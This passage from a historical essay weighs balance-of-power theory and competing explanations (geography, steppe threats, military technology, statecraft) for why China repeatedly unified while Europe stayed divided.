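Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why balancing fails, including free riding and doubt about who the main threat is. If several powers want to dominate, stopping one may clear the way for the next, as the defeat of Qi did for Qin. Reforms that would strengthen a threatened state also hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them. Some conquerors are much better than others at governing what they take, so they gain more strength from each conquest. But an expanding empire also meets peoples from outside the system, who may learn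 to organise states and armies of their own.

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four recent books on the subject and agreed that evidence was mounting against balance as the normal condition. He also separated the theory that systems tend towards balance from theories about when particular states balance. Theories of the second kind can be right even if the first is wrong, because states may often resist a conqueror and still lose.

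The choice of cases affects all these results. Kaufman and colleagues had good reason to look outside modern Europe, because scholars had built the theory on European history and couldn't test it fairly on the same evidence. But their cases aren't a random sample. Historians know a lot about Assyria, Rome and Qin partly because these states conquered their neighbours and left records. Regions where small states survived for centuries may have attracted less attention.

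The Chinese system in Hui's study lasted 435 years and ended when one state conquered the rest. That outcome supports domination, but most of the period supports balance, because no state held even half the territory until about 257 BC. Levine and Modica's count for China begins in 221 BC, so it leaves those centuries out.

Deciding where a system ends is equally hard. Rome took the whole Mediterranean, but the Parthian Empire to the east destroyed a large Roman army in 53 BC and remained independent. The Han emperors ruled all the lands Qin had conquered, yet for decades they sent silk, grain and princesses to the Xiongnu, a nomadic confederation to the north, to keep the peace. Whether either empire took "everything" depends on whether we count these neighbours. Kaufman and colleagues treat a system as hierarchical if one power dominates most of it, so they can include Rome despite Parthia.

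The survey also defines hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, so a state can live under a hegemon without being eliminated. Ming China claimed a higher rank than Korea and Vietnam and received tribute from both. It occupied Vietnam for twenty years in the early fifteenth century before a revolt drove it out, but it didn't try to annex Korea. An actor with limited aims might find Korea's position tolerable. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that balances of power fail than that small states disappear.

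### Why was China united and Europe divided?

China has been under one government for much of its history since Qin, but Europe has not been since Rome. The biologist and geographer Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Europe's mountains, peninsulas and islands protected separate states, while China had fewer internal barriers.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng tested this with a simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into small hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbouring states sometimes fight, and the one with more productive land is more likely to win and absorb the other. Mountains, seas and harsh climates make conquest harder, and conquered land can break away.

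China tends to unify early in these simulations, while Europe stays divided. Differences in terrain are enough to produce this contrast, since it still appears when all land is equally productive. But they aren't necessary, because the contrast also appears without terrain barriers if the land keeps its real productivity. In that case, one state can grow from northern China's large, fertile core. China loses its head start only when the simulations remove the differences in both terrain and productivity.

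Levine and Modica doubt the geographical argument. They cite a map by the economic historian Philip Hoffman as a reason not to assume that Europe's terrain is more divided than China's. The simulation partly addresses this objection, because its results depend on where the mountains are as well as how many there are. Much of China's high ground lies around the edges of its main plains, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate some of Europe's richest regions.

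Hui points out that the Qin and Taihang mountains and the Yellow, Yangtze and Huai rivers had helped separate states form and survive, but did not stop Qin from uniting the region. Kaufman and colleagues also found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The sea slowed Persia's advance into Greece but gave Rome its best supply route.

A second explanation is the threat from the steppe, the grassland north of China from which nomadic cavalry raided farming country. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Koyama and Sng argued that China faced one severe threat from one direction, which a single large state could meet best. In their account, Europe faced weaker threats from several sides, so several centres of defence made more sense. Levine and Modica object that India also faced invaders mainly from one direction but usually remained divided.

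Their own explanation combines military technology with outsiders that help keep a region divided. The Channel didn't keep Julius Caesar out of Britain, but after 1400 better ships and standing navies let England interfere on the Continent at little risk. In China, they argue, Genghis Khan's conquests weakened the outsiders and cleared the way for lasting empires. India had strong outsiders but got modern artillery late, so its competing states stayed under military elites.

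Hui's main explanation is what rulers did. Europe's early would-be conquerors, France and the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices. This raised armies quickly but left the state poorer and less able to govern what it won. The French king Charles VII had created a standing cavalry force in 1445 and raised taxes sharply, but his successors chose the easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. European rulers also broke promises less blatantly than Qin did, and didn't slaughter defeated European armies.

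The French Revolution brought conscription, direct administration and promotion by merit, and France then came close to dominating the Continent. But it still depended on allies for half of the 600,000 men Napoleon raised against Russia in 1812. Qin reportedly raised an army of the same size against Chu from its own population, although France alone probably had more people than all the Warring States together. (Ancient army figures are unreliable, so the comparison is only rough.)

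Qin finished its conquests about twelve years before the Xiongnu united under a strong ruler, and more than 1,400 years before Genghis Khan's invasions. Nomads had raided the northern states earlier, but a great steppe empire can't have caused China's first unification. The steppe threat and the Mongol conquests better explain why China later stayed united or reunited.

Cannon also cannot explain why Europe was divided, since it had been divided for about nine centuries before they arrived. Levine and Modica mainly use cannon to explain what kind of states survived there.

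France's rise is the best evidence for Hui's view. Europe's mountains were the same in 1810 as in 1700, yet a reformed French state conquered far more than Louis XIV had. Geography changes too slowly to explain that difference. It also can't explain why Qin succeeded after three centuries of failed bids in China, since the rivers and plains were the same throughout.

But Hui's argument is weaker on the longer record. China split apart several times after Qin and came together again under the Sui in 589, the Mongols in 1279 and the Manchus in the seventeenth century. These conquerors differed widely in methods and origins, and probably not all of them were more skilful than every ruler in Europe. Hui answers that Qin's system of officials made the empire easier to rebuild. But Rome left laws, roads and a tradition of imperial rule, and Charlemagne, Charles V and Napoleon still failed to rebuild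 its empire.

Geography seems to explain the long-run pattern better, while statecraft better explains when particular conquests happened. The simulation can't show how much the defenders could have changed, because its states never form coalitions, bribe ministers or break treaties. A firmer vertical alliance before 260 BC might well have saved the six states from Qin, but they would then have had to unite again against the next state that tried to conquer them all.
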